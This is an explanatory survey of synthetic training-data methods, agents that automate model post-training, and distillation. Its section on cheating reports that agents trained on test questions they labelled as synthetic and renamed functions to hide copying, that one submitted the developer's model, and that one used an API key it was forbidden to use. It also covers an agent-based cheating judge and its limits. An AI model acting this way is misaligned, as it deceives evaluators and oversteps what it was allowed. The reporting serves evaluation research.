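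Repetition was a serious problem even in English. When GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 200 question-answering examples from a fixed prompt, 120 were duplicates. The team then added a random sample of earlier outputs to each new prompt, which cut the duplicates to 25. They also raised the sampling temperature as the dataset grew. If the teacher model gave several answers to the same question, the team kept the most frequent one.

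### Rewriting a related dataset row by row

A dataset can contain the right material in the wrong form. *Better Synthetic Data by Retrieving and Transforming Existing Datasets* (Gandhi, Gala and colleagues, 2024) presents DataTune, which has the teacher convert it. DataFinder first proposes 25 datasets based on their descriptions. GPT-4-Turbo then chooses among them using their descriptions, column names and a few sample rows. For a multiple-choice maths task, for example, GSM8K and math_qa both look suitable from their descriptions, but only the columns show that math_qa has answer options. The system repeats the choice several times and takes the most frequent result, which can be that no dataset fits.

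The paper's worked example is a task in which the model has to pick the right English description of some Python code. The search finds a dataset of programming problems with their solutions and test cases. GPT-4-Turbo expands the short task description into a fuller one and discards the irrelevant columns. Then it writes a plan, once for the whole dataset:

1. Take the code from the "solutions" column and work out what it does.
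2. Write one correct description and several plausible wrong ones.
3. Put the code and the descriptions in the input, and the correct description in the output.
4. Skip any row that has no Python code.

GPT-3.5-turbo carries out this plan on each row. If a solution adds up the even numbers in a list, the new row could look like this (the row is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper):

- Input: Python code: print(sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)). Choice: Prints the sum of the even numbers. Choice: Prints how many numbers are even. Choice: Prints the sum of every second number.
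- Output: Prints the sum of the even numbers.

Only the code comes from the dataset. If the teacher misreads it, the mistake goes straight into the training data.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They trained the student model, Mistral-7B, on 3,000 examples per task from each source. A score of 0 matches chance, and 100 matches a human expert.

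| Model or training data | Average | Code | Event times | Maths | Russian medicine | Cause and effect | Implied yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 68.0 | 75.6 | 50.6 | 30.4 | 90.6 | 96.7 | 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 29.8 | 62.3 | −2.5 | 2.9 | 39.8 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Retrieved data, unchanged | 25.2 | 62.3 | −4.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 52.9 | 39.9 |
| Generated data | 33.3 | 60.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 54.0 | 37.2 | 41.9 |
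| DataTune | 36.2 | 71.2 | −2.1 | 1.3 | 48.0 | 56.9 | 41.9 |
| Prompt2Model | 40.0 | 73.4 | −2.0 | 4.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 | 44.0 |
| DataTune and generated data | 44.5 | 84.5 | 16.9 | 8.1 | 68.0 | 41.2 | 48.0 |

DataTune alone did slightly better than generated data alone, and combining the two did best. The combination's lead over Prompt2Model, which also had 6,000 examples, is 4.5 points in the table, but the paper's text gives 8.3. The combination won on every task except the Russian one, where it lost by 18 points. For that task, the plan called for translating the Russian source data into English but not for translating the results back, so the student was trained on English instead of Russian. Because the same plan is applied to every row, a mistake in it can affect the whole dataset.

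All the student models scored far lower on average than GPT-3.5-turbo, which had rewritten their training data. The best student beat it only at describing code. A developer who was free to use GPT-3.5-turbo therefore gave up a good deal of accuracy to get a small model they could run independently. Both models are now old, and the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The comparison of the data itself has held up better over time. When the teacher wrote examples from scratch, more than half were near-duplicates on three of the five tasks examined, and DataTune almost eliminated these. On the code task, generated examples averaged 2.5 word pairs found nowhere else in the set, compared with 14.9 for DataTune and 13.2 for the real benchmark. On the Russian and event-time tasks, DataTune's examples were less diverse than generated ones, and they trained a worse student on both.

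GPT-3.5-turbo also rated DataTune's examples as harder than the generated ones on every task it rated except the Russian one. The team worried that harder examples would have more wrong answers, so they checked 300 of each kind by hand for the code task. They found that 88% of DataTune's examples and 86.6% of the generated ones were correct, a difference of about four examples.

DataTune queries its teacher once per row, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of rows. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the teacher could instead write a program that carries out the plan. That would work for merging or reformatting columns, but an ordinary script can't write the descriptions in the code example.

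### Turning plain documents into tasks

A law firm or a hospital may have thousands of documents but no labelled data. Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, trained an open-weight model called Bonito for this situation. It takes a passage and a type of task, such as yes-or-no questions, and generates an instruction with an answer.

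To train the model, the team rearranged existing instruction data. They took 323 PromptSource templates from 38 datasets whose tasks involve a passage, and labelled each template with one of 16 task types. They then used the passage and task type as the input and the finished task as the output, and trained Mistral-7B on the resulting 1.65 million examples. Users can run the trained model on their own hardware, so they don't have to send private documents to an outside company.

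They tested Bonito on seven datasets, including medical abstracts, privacy policies and contracts. An untuned Mistral-7B had an average F1 score of 27.6 out of 100. Further training to predict the next word of the documents brought it to 32.0, and training on Bonito's tasks brought it to 66.7. A version of Mistral-7B that the team had already instruction-tuned rose from 52.8 to 67.9 with Bonito's tasks and fell to 52.0 with next-word training.

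A further experiment suggests that nearly all of the student's original gain came from practice at the kind of task, rather than from learning about medicine and contracts. Nayak and colleagues trained Mistral-7B directly on the parts of Bonito's own training data that had the right task types, with no documents from the new fields. This student scored 67.5. Training on Bonito's tasks then raised the score to 68.4, or to 70.0 when the tasks came from a version of Bonito trained only on those types. The documents therefore added 0.9 to 2.5 points.

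Bonito's answers are also less reliable than copied ones. GPT-4o gave the same answer as Bonito to 71% to 76% of Bonito's questions, depending on the dataset. In the medical set, Bonito tended to answer yes or no where GPT-4o answered that the passage didn't settle the question.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the teacher less to write and used far more documents. They collected requests that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums. A small model turned these into about 18 million templates by replacing specific names and topics with gaps, and it described the kind of document that would suit each template. A search model then matched each document with six templates. Another small model filled the gaps and selected an answer from the document, with at least 80% of the answer's text copied. The model only marked where each copied passage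 began and ended, and software inserted the rest. A judge model scored the results from 1 to 5, and the pipeline kept those that scored at least 4.

The pipeline produces enough data to replace ordinary pretraining. Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on about 300 billion tokens of web documents and another on the same number of tokens of instructions and answers made from those documents. On MixEval, a selection of questions from academic benchmarks, the first model scored 24.0% and the second 33.0%. The best alternative method, which converts the documents into plain questions and answers, gave 27.1%. Part of the nine-point gain over ordinary pretraining probably comes from format, since the tests consist of questions and the first model was trained only on documents. A short round of instruction tuning might close some of that gap. The lead over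 the alternative method is harder to explain by format and may come from the variety of real users' requests. The pipeline fails most often on long templates, which are hard to match with a document and hard to fill.

*Mimir* (2026), which describes a model with under 2 billion parameters, applies a stricter rule to some of its data. The answer must appear verbatim in the source text, and an automatic auditor checks that it does. This prevents invented answers, but it also limits the tasks to those whose answers can be copied from a document.

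### Inventing everything from a description

With no dataset and no documents, the teacher has to supply the subject matter too. *TarGEN* (Gupta, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) generates data in four steps. One of its tasks is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. ChatGPT first lists settings, such as a book review or a film script, to vary the subject matter. Next it produces "seeds", which for this task are words with several meanings, along with their definitions. Third, it writes an example to fit a label chosen in advance. If the label is "true", it writes two sentences that use "bank" in the same sense, and if "false", two that use it in different senses. Finally, it rereads each example and corrects the label where necessary.

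The third step amounts to running the task backwards. If *f* is the task, which assigns a label to each example, the teacher has to act as a function *G* for which

$$f(G(l, i)) = l$$

where *l* is the chosen label and *i* is the seed. The developer can then ask for equal numbers of each label. Self-Instruct had already used the same order for classification.

The team recreated eight tasks from SuperGLUE, a standard test of language understanding, and trained five small models on either the original or the synthetic data. The models' average scores on the original tests were 1.1 to 1.7 points higher with the synthetic data, or 2.0 to 3.2 points higher when the training examples included instructions. For a larger model, T5-3B, the correction step alone raised scores by 5.9% on average.

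Surprisingly, the invented examples beat the benchmark's own training set. Balanced labels may have helped. ChatGPT may also have learned about SuperGLUE's tasks in training, since the benchmark was already well known. Gupta and colleagues found no original examples in the synthetic data, which rules out copying, but ChatGPT could still have been familiar with the tasks. They also wrote separate prompts for each task. Their results therefore don't show how well the method would work on a new task, which is the use they propose for it.

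More recent work tries to avoid the hand-written prompts. *DS²-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) starts from a single definition of the task. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, lists 50 keywords, then extends the list towards the basics a learner needs first and towards specialist topics. It also adds keywords from retrieved documents. For each keyword, it writes questions at six levels taken from educational theory, ranging from recalling a fact to creating something new. It then answers each question several times, and the system keeps the most common answer or drops the question if too few answers agree.

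Repetition was still a problem with this newer teacher. When the team used a version of Self-Instruct to write maths questions with the same model, the questions clustered around a few phrases such as "solve" and "equation". Using the keywords made them much more varied. One author checked 500 examples and judged 92% to 97% of the instructions valid, similar to or slightly higher than the share in Self-Instruct's original data. The answers improved more clearly, with 91% to 95% judged valid, compared with 58% for Self-Instruct.

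Over seven benchmarks, the average score of Llama 3 8B rose from 14.3% to 42.8%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 48.9% to 55.0%. Llama's gain is misleading because, before training, it scored only 9.8% on LogiQA, a four-option multiple-choice logic test on which guessing would give 25%. It must often have failed to answer in the expected form, and any set of consistently formatted examples would help with that. Qwen's gain of about six points is a better measure of what the method adds. Xu and colleagues also report that the gains shrink as the student gets larger. The agreement check removes questions that the teacher answers inconsistently, but it keeps those to which the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time.

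*AutoSynth* (2025) automates the design of data-generation workflows by searching through possible ones without reference data. This cut human work from five to seven hours to 30 minutes. But in human preference tests, its win rates were 40% to 51%, compared with 96% to 99% for workflows designed by experts. *AutoTrainess* (2026) has AI agents run the whole process, from finding the data to training the model.

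### Matching the questions to the student

None of these methods checks whether the student can already do what the examples teach. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, built that check into the process. They also replaced imitation of the teacher's answers with reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The user provides a description of the task and of its input and output formats, and the procedure then runs as follows:

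1. The teacher, GPT-4o, derives keywords from the description, and a search finds relevant passages in a source such as Wikipedia.
2. The teacher writes 500 questions based on the passages. It answers each several times, and the majority answer counts as correct.
3. The student tries every question once. The teacher writes harder versions of those it solved and easier versions of those it missed.
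4. The student tries all the questions again, several times each, and the system selects the 500 most useful.
5. The student trains on these by reinforcement learning.

If the student gets *c* of its *L* attempts right in the fourth step, the question *s* receives the score

$$\text{score}(s) = \begin{cases} c/L & \text{if } c > 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

and the system takes the questions with the lowest scores. With eight attempts, a question that the student solved once scores 0.125 and comes near the front. One that it always solved scores 1, and so does one that it never solved, which may be too hard or have a wrong answer. The reason lies in the training method, which compares a group of the student's answers to the same question. If all of them are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the student learns nothing.

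On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, the student Qwen2.5-7B had these results:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Imitating 500 human-written examples | 74.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on 500 human-written examples | 91.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on 500 synthetic examples | 91.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on all 7,473 human-written examples | 92.1% |

The synthetic questions worked as well as the same number of human-written ones, so the method saves the cost of annotation. But the large gain comes from reinforcement learning, which worked about equally well with either kind of question. The teacher's strength also mattered little. When Guo and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the student still reached 89.8%, one point above that teacher's own score. With the base version of Llama 3.2 3B as the student, training failed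 on both kinds of question. The team attributes this to the model not checking its work or going back when a step fails.

This suggests that the training mostly brings out abilities the student already has. The results in medicine are consistent with this, since training on 500 questions can't teach much of what a doctor has to know. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the student improved from 53.0% to 61.9%, while GPT-4o scored 91.5%.

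Adjusting the difficulty helped. Without it, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.2% on LogiQA and was 89.1% on GSM8K. The teacher's first questions for LogiQA and MedQA had been mostly too easy. The teacher also tended to stay too close to any example the user supplied. Given one algebra problem about the degree of a polynomial, it wrote three more on the same topic. The team then had it summarise the general pattern of the task first, which made the next three problems almost too varied, with one on elliptic curves.

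*SynCo* (2026) found that a teacher's estimates of the difficulty of its own questions are nearly worthless, although they would take less compute to obtain. Only 16.8% of the tasks its generator labelled "learnable" gave the student anything to learn from. Most of the useful tasks had other labels, and the correlation between label and usefulness was 0.009. This also casts doubt on the difficulty ratings in the DataTune study, which came from a model and not from the student's results.

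Other recent systems therefore measure a task's difficulty by having a model attempt it. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), the teacher revises a programming task over several rounds according to how often a student solves it. The teacher's own model, set to reason less, stands in for the student, and the paper predicts better results with the real one. *SKT* (2026), which generates tasks for training agents, has a fixed model attempt each task several times and sends back tasks the model passes too often. It also runs a reference solution in a clean workspace to check that the task can be solved.

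### The methods compared

Checks of this kind make a dataset more expensive to produce. Dynosaur's cost depends on the number of source datasets, whereas the methods in this section need new text for each example, and those with the strictest checks also need several attempts at each question.

| Method | What the developer starts with | What the teacher writes | How the cost grows | Typical failure |
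|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt2Model | A prompt and, if possible, a related dataset | About half of the examples, in full | With each generated example; retrieved rows are free | Repetitive examples, or no suitable student |
| DataTune | A task description and a related dataset | A plan, then a new version of each row | One query per row | One bad plan spoils every row |
| Bonito | Documents and a task type | A question and answer for each passage | With each passage, on the user's own hardware | Answers that the passage doesn't support |
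| FineInstructions | Documents and real users' requests | The filled-in request and a few linking words | With each document, though copying keeps it low | Long templates that fit no document well |
| TarGEN | A task description and prompts designed for it | Everything, including corrected labels | Writing and checking for each example | Wrong labels on difficult tasks |
| DS²-Instruct | A task definition | Everything | Several answers per question | Errors that the teacher makes consistently |
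| Synthetic Data RL | A task definition and a library of texts | Questions and reference answers | Several teacher answers and many student attempts per question | A student that doesn't respond to reinforcement learning |

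## Can AI agents find and build the training data on their own?

Prompt2Model and DataTune follow steps that their designers fixed in advance, whereas an agent chooses its own. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a command line and web search, reading the result of each command before deciding what to do next. Given a goal, it can look for datasets, read their cards, write a script that selects and reformats rows, train a model, examine the model's mistakes and revise the data. The leading agents can now complete this whole process, although some of them cheat. On a narrow target they sometimes get better results than the company that made the model, but over a wider range of tasks they are still far behind.

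### One job from start to finish

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, print a shortened log of one such job. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, and it had to improve the base version of Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It had ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used for training. The job went as follows:

1. The agent tested the untrained model on 20 problems. It solved none.
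2. It searched the web for a particular set of coding instructions and wrote a training script. The script dropped any example that contained one of more than 70 function names from the test.
3. It began training on 203,178 examples, but the run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through.
4. It cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The model now solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
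5. With 48 minutes left, it trained once more on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%.

The job cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model. The agent's worst mistake was misjudging how long training would take, and it recovered without help. Its web search is less impressive, because the query already contained the dataset's name. Fetching a well-known dataset that the agent could recall is easier than discovering an obscure one that fits.

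### Scores on PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues gave agents 28 jobs of this kind, pairing four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven benchmarks. The agents got no starter code or data. They could use any method and any data except the benchmark's test questions, as long as they trained the base model they had been given. The overall score is a weighted average in which benchmark *i* has a weight proportional to

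$$\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where the two scores belong to the developers' own instruction-tuned models and to the untrained base models. A benchmark on which the developers gained little therefore counts for more.

In March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, with 23.2% against 51.1% for the official models:

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models, few-shot | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models |
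|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
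| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The few-shot column shows results for untrained models given worked examples in the prompt and no chat formatting. Outside function calling and science, Opus 4.6's training gave slightly better results than few-shot prompting on one benchmark and worse results on four.

Function calling (turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program) accounts for over a third of the agent's gain over the base models. Another quarter or so comes from GPQA, where the score rose from 8.5% to 25.5%. Random guessing would score 25%, so most of the GPQA gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the required form.

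Agents also beat the models' developers on function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developers' version. Agents had one narrower win on GPQA, by 33% to 31%. These comparisons are not like for like, because the developers had far more computing power but were building a general assistant, while the agent had only one test to prepare for.

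Scores have risen since. The ICML 2026 abstract of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) list official results from version 1.1 of the benchmark, including 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. In their own runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4%. Their setup gave the agents some extra guidance, but GPT-5.5 scored almost the same in it (27.8%) as in the official results (27.2%).

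Rank and colleagues had predicted that agents would reach about 30% fairly easily, since correct formatting would be enough, but would probably need reinforcement learning, new methods or distillation from a stronger model to go much further. According to Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek's agent used distillation, with a larger model as the teacher, in 10 runs, compared with two for GLM-5.2 and none for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The rules allow this if the teacher runs locally. Six of the ten runs were on health advice or creative writing, where there is no simple answer to check and a good teacher's text is especially useful.

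### Cheating and how the benchmark handles it

In the March study, Rank and colleagues found three main kinds of misconduct:

- **Training on test data.** Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them directly. Others put them in scripts that described them as synthetic examples, and in one case the agent changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.
- **Submitting someone else's model.** After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 handed in the developer's official model. A comment in its script admitted this.
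- **Using credentials without permission.** Some benchmarks need an OpenAI key because an OpenAI model grades the answers. The instructions forbade any other use of the key. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the rule early in one run, then used the key hours later to generate training data. By then the rule had probably dropped out of the text that the model could still read.

To detect cheating, the team had another agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run and check whether the training data included test material and whether the submitted model came from the assigned base model. Runs it flagged received the untrained model's score. The agent's printed instructions don't mention the OpenAI key. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge can miss violations and flag innocent runs.

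In one audit, the judge flagged 23 cases of contaminated data across five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 of them, in 84 runs. Since it also scored highest on the benchmark, the paper suggests that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But the evidence for a general trend is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no violations.

Some of the contamination may have been accidental. On Hugging Face, the function-calling benchmark's evaluation data is in a subset called "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, with three of the four base models. The same agent scored 89% on this benchmark. That run presumably passed the judge, since otherwise it would have received the base model's score, but the result warrants more caution than the other wins.

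The penalty is also mild, since an agent caught cheating gets the base model's score, the same as one that tried honestly and made no improvement. PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter version that OpenAI introduced in the GPT-5.6 system card, gives cheaters zero, which is also the base model's score on its scale. A low penalty matters more if developers use such scores to train agents, because an agent that would otherwise fail loses no reward by cheating.

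### Teaching the job to smaller agents

Gao and colleagues have begun to train agents for this work. Their pipeline searched three years of papers from major AI conferences and an existing evaluation library for datasets that could serve as targets, then turned them into 281 post-training tasks called RSI-Dojo. Frontier models had up to five hours to attempt each task, and the team recorded every command and result. They then discarded sessions with detected cheating, no measurable improvement, or bad habits such as trying one setting after another without looking at the model's errors. They used the remaining 324 sessions to train two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

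The Lite scores below run from 0 for the base models to 100 for the official ones:

| Agent | PostTrainBench | PostTrainBench-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before | 7.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after | 16.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before | 13.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 62.9 |

Before training, the larger Qwen model completed a training run in 15 of the 28 jobs and improved the base model in 11. After training, it completed a run in all 28 and improved the base model in 26. Much of what it learned was therefore how to complete a training run.

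The paper does not name the teachers, describing them only as frontier models weaker than GLM-5.2. The recordings come from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and include summaries of the model's reasoning. That would fit GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which both scored below GLM-5.2, but it is weak evidence because the team also ran Chinese models through Codex. The student slightly outscored GLM-5.2 on the full benchmark, so it probably outscored its teachers too. The most likely reason is that it trained only on the sessions that went well.

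The team tested the filters separately on the Lite benchmark. A student model scored 30.7 when they filtered only for bad habits, 26.1 when they filtered only for results, and 53.3 when they used both filters. However, more than half of the gain from 30.7 to 53.3 comes from function calling, and agents' function-calling scores in the March study varied enormously from run to run.

These results also give little evidence about whether agents can find data. Gao and colleagues downloaded suitable datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had used in published runs, and the student models had no web search tool. The students learned to choose among datasets already on the machine and to prepare them.

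### Choosing from what is available

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied only the choice of training data. Their agents picked 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Each agent had ten attempts and saw the benchmark scores after each one.

The untrained model averaged 28.8 over eight benchmarks, and training on the full pool raised that to 37.1. The best of ten random selections scored 32.5. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7 over three sessions, slightly above the 33.3 of ICONS, a published selection method. It used 1.5% of the data and achieved 59% of the full pool's improvement. But each session's score is the best of ten attempts, measured on the same benchmarks that guided the agent's choices, while ICONS has a single score, so a lead of 0.4 points is too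 small to show that the agent's choices were better.

The agents also explored very little. In one session that the paper describes in full, Claude Code began by balancing the sources in the pool, and eight of its ten attempts varied earlier ideas, mostly by changing the proportions. Agents kept this habit when given a list of other strategies or access to research papers, but changed it when required to cite, implement and adapt an earlier method at every attempt. Under that rule, an agent combined two ideas by keeping the examples that were hardest for the model and removing those that were probably hard only because they were faulty. Its selection beat the published methods with a tenth as much data.

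*DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the exploration into the system. Its agent works through a tree of experiments with two kinds of step. In one, it searches the web and repositories for new datasets, screens them by metadata, column structure, size and sample rows, and adds the promising ones to a shared pool. In the other, it selects data from the pool, cleans and combines it, and trains a model to see whether the score improves. A shared memory records what each step tried, and after each training run a controller decides whether to keep refining the current data or look for more.

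The resulting model scored 31.02% on GPQA, compared with 30.35% for the official one. The paper describes this as surpassing the official model, but the difference is about three questions on a 448-question test. The stronger result is on a set of machine-learning competitions, where the agent raised the share of medal-winning entries by 32% by changing only the data.

### How far agents can rely on metadata

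An agent that screens datasets this way depends on what the publishers wrote about them. Chen, Alrashed and colleagues (2026) measured how much structured metadata helps in *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* They gave 58 short queries, such as "air quality baltimore", to two agents built on the same Gemini model. One agent used ordinary Google Search, and the other searched 90 million records in Google Dataset Search, which covers only pages that describe their datasets in a standard machine-readable form.

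About 60% of each agent's results were highly relevant, but the Dataset Search agent, which used structured metadata, more often found data that a program could use. Of its results, 71.4% offered a machine-readable download, compared with 48.7% for the ordinary search agent, which more often returned articles about data or the front page of a portal. By the paper's strictest standard, 46.4% of the Dataset Search agent's results passed, compared with 28.0% of the ordinary search agent's, though that standard partly favours the Dataset Search agent because it requires the page to have a metadata record. The Dataset Search agent returned better results, but it found nothing for 18 of the 58 queries, compared with two for the ordinary search agent. In total, the Dataset Search agent found 52 fully usable datasets and the ordinary search agent found 46, so an agent that can discard bad results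 loses little by searching the open web.

Models can also write missing metadata, but their descriptions are not always true to the data. In *Faithful or Findable?*, Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026) had a model rewrite the records of about 1,000 datasets to make them easier to find. The rewrites gave the best search results when the model saw only the old record, raising a standard ranking score for keyword search from 0.449 to 0.478. But a judge model found support in the old record for only 53% of the claims in these rewrites. When the model also had a statistical summary of the data, 82% of its claims had support, and the ranking score was 0.464. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since the judge had less evidence to check them against when there was no summary. The judge found outright contradictions in about 5% of claims without the summary and 0.6% with it.

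In *Less Is More?*, Gan, Das and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between how good a description sounds and how much information it is based on. Four small open-weight models described 252 datasets from London's open data portal. A judge model scored descriptions written from the title alone 0.07 to 0.22 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those written from the title and column names. In most cases, adding sample rows recovered only part of the loss. But the title-only descriptions could include invented details, such as how often the publisher updates the data, and the judge could not check them. When a dataset had no description, Dynosaur's teacher worked from column names and sample rows, so it had access to at least some of the data.

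None of these three studies trained a model on the datasets it found or described, so it is still unknown how much bad metadata harms a student model. An agent can catch some errors, but not all, by reading the rows and testing the data in training. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a system that turned public records into 14 datasets for prediction tasks in three and a half days, at about $2.74 each. One dataset is for predicting whether companies that win a first research grant go on to win a larger one. Its description says that companies were selected without using any information about the outcome, but the code left some out because of their later grants. The model that reviewed the dataset had the code and part of the description. It noted that the code excluded companies whose later grant records were unclear, judged that this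 matched the rule, and approved the dataset without requesting repairs. Other agents then trained prediction models on the dataset, and those experiments finished with the error still in the data.

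## What does a weaker model learn from a stronger model's answers?

A student model easily picks up the form of its teacher's answers, such as their length, layout and tone, but gaining the teacher's ability is harder. In 2023, models trained on ChatGPT's answers came to sound like it without getting better at coding, problem solving or factual questions. Since 2025, students trained on long reasoning traces have made large gains in maths, code and science, apparently in large part by making better use of what they had already learned. They still learn few facts beyond those in their training examples.

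### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023, many people believed that models such as Alpaca had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They collected this text for free from what users had already posted online, including about 50,000 conversations on ShareGPT. About 70 Mechanical Turk workers then compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer.

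The workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on the benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (factual questions with answers in Wikipedia). Training on more ChatGPT output didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The students had learned style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training, and the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time when it answered the same prompt again. GPT-4 judged that 57% of LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone before training and 99% did after the first 20 million tokens.

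One of the paper's examples is a question about how actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. ChatGPT's answer has an overview, a numbered list and a summary, and it correctly explains that these methods add a second network, the critic, whose estimates make the learning signal less noisy. The student's answer has the same layout, but it wrongly states that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the basic method has no critic. Because both answers are well organised, a worker who had never studied the subject might not notice the error.

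Lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the workers' ratings, because GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. The team also left coding prompts out of the comparison because the workers couldn't review them reliably, which removed one of the areas where mistakes would have been easiest to prove.

### Imitating one task or everything

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish broad imitation, which aims to copy everything a model does, from local imitation, which aims at one task. For the local version, they took ten question-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

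| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad: ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Local: 6,000 short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Local imitation closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. Broad imitation made both models worse.

Part of this difference probably comes from format, since exact matching penalises chatty answers. The 6,000 local examples had answers of just a few words, as the test requires. Those examples also can't have covered many of the facts in the test, so the local students probably got better at producing facts that LLaMA had already learned.

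Gudibande and colleagues interpret their results similarly. They think a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and a modest amount of further training only teaches it to use that knowledge. They warn that training a model on answers that depend on knowledge it lacks may teach it to guess. They conclude that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, and that developers of open models should build better base models. But they note that they tried only simple ways of collecting data.

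### From explanations to reasoning traces

In June 2023, Microsoft introduced Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on several million answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The prompts asked these teacher models to explain their steps. Microsoft reported large gains on reasoning tests over Vicuna, an earlier imitation of ChatGPT trained on fewer answers, which showed less of the reasoning behind them.

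In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the result that changed most people's minds. Its model R1 writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, which it learned to do mainly through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to maths, coding and logic problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and trained six open-weight Qwen and Llama models on them. This training was ordinary instruction tuning, with no reinforcement learning.

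DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps. The table compares the two approaches, with R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o for reference. MATH-500, like AIME, contains competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
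| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's output | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's output | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored higher on every test than one trained directly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek compared the two methods only at this size and didn't count the resources used to create R1. The result is good evidence that copying takes fewer resources once a strong teacher exists, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, since R1 depended on it.

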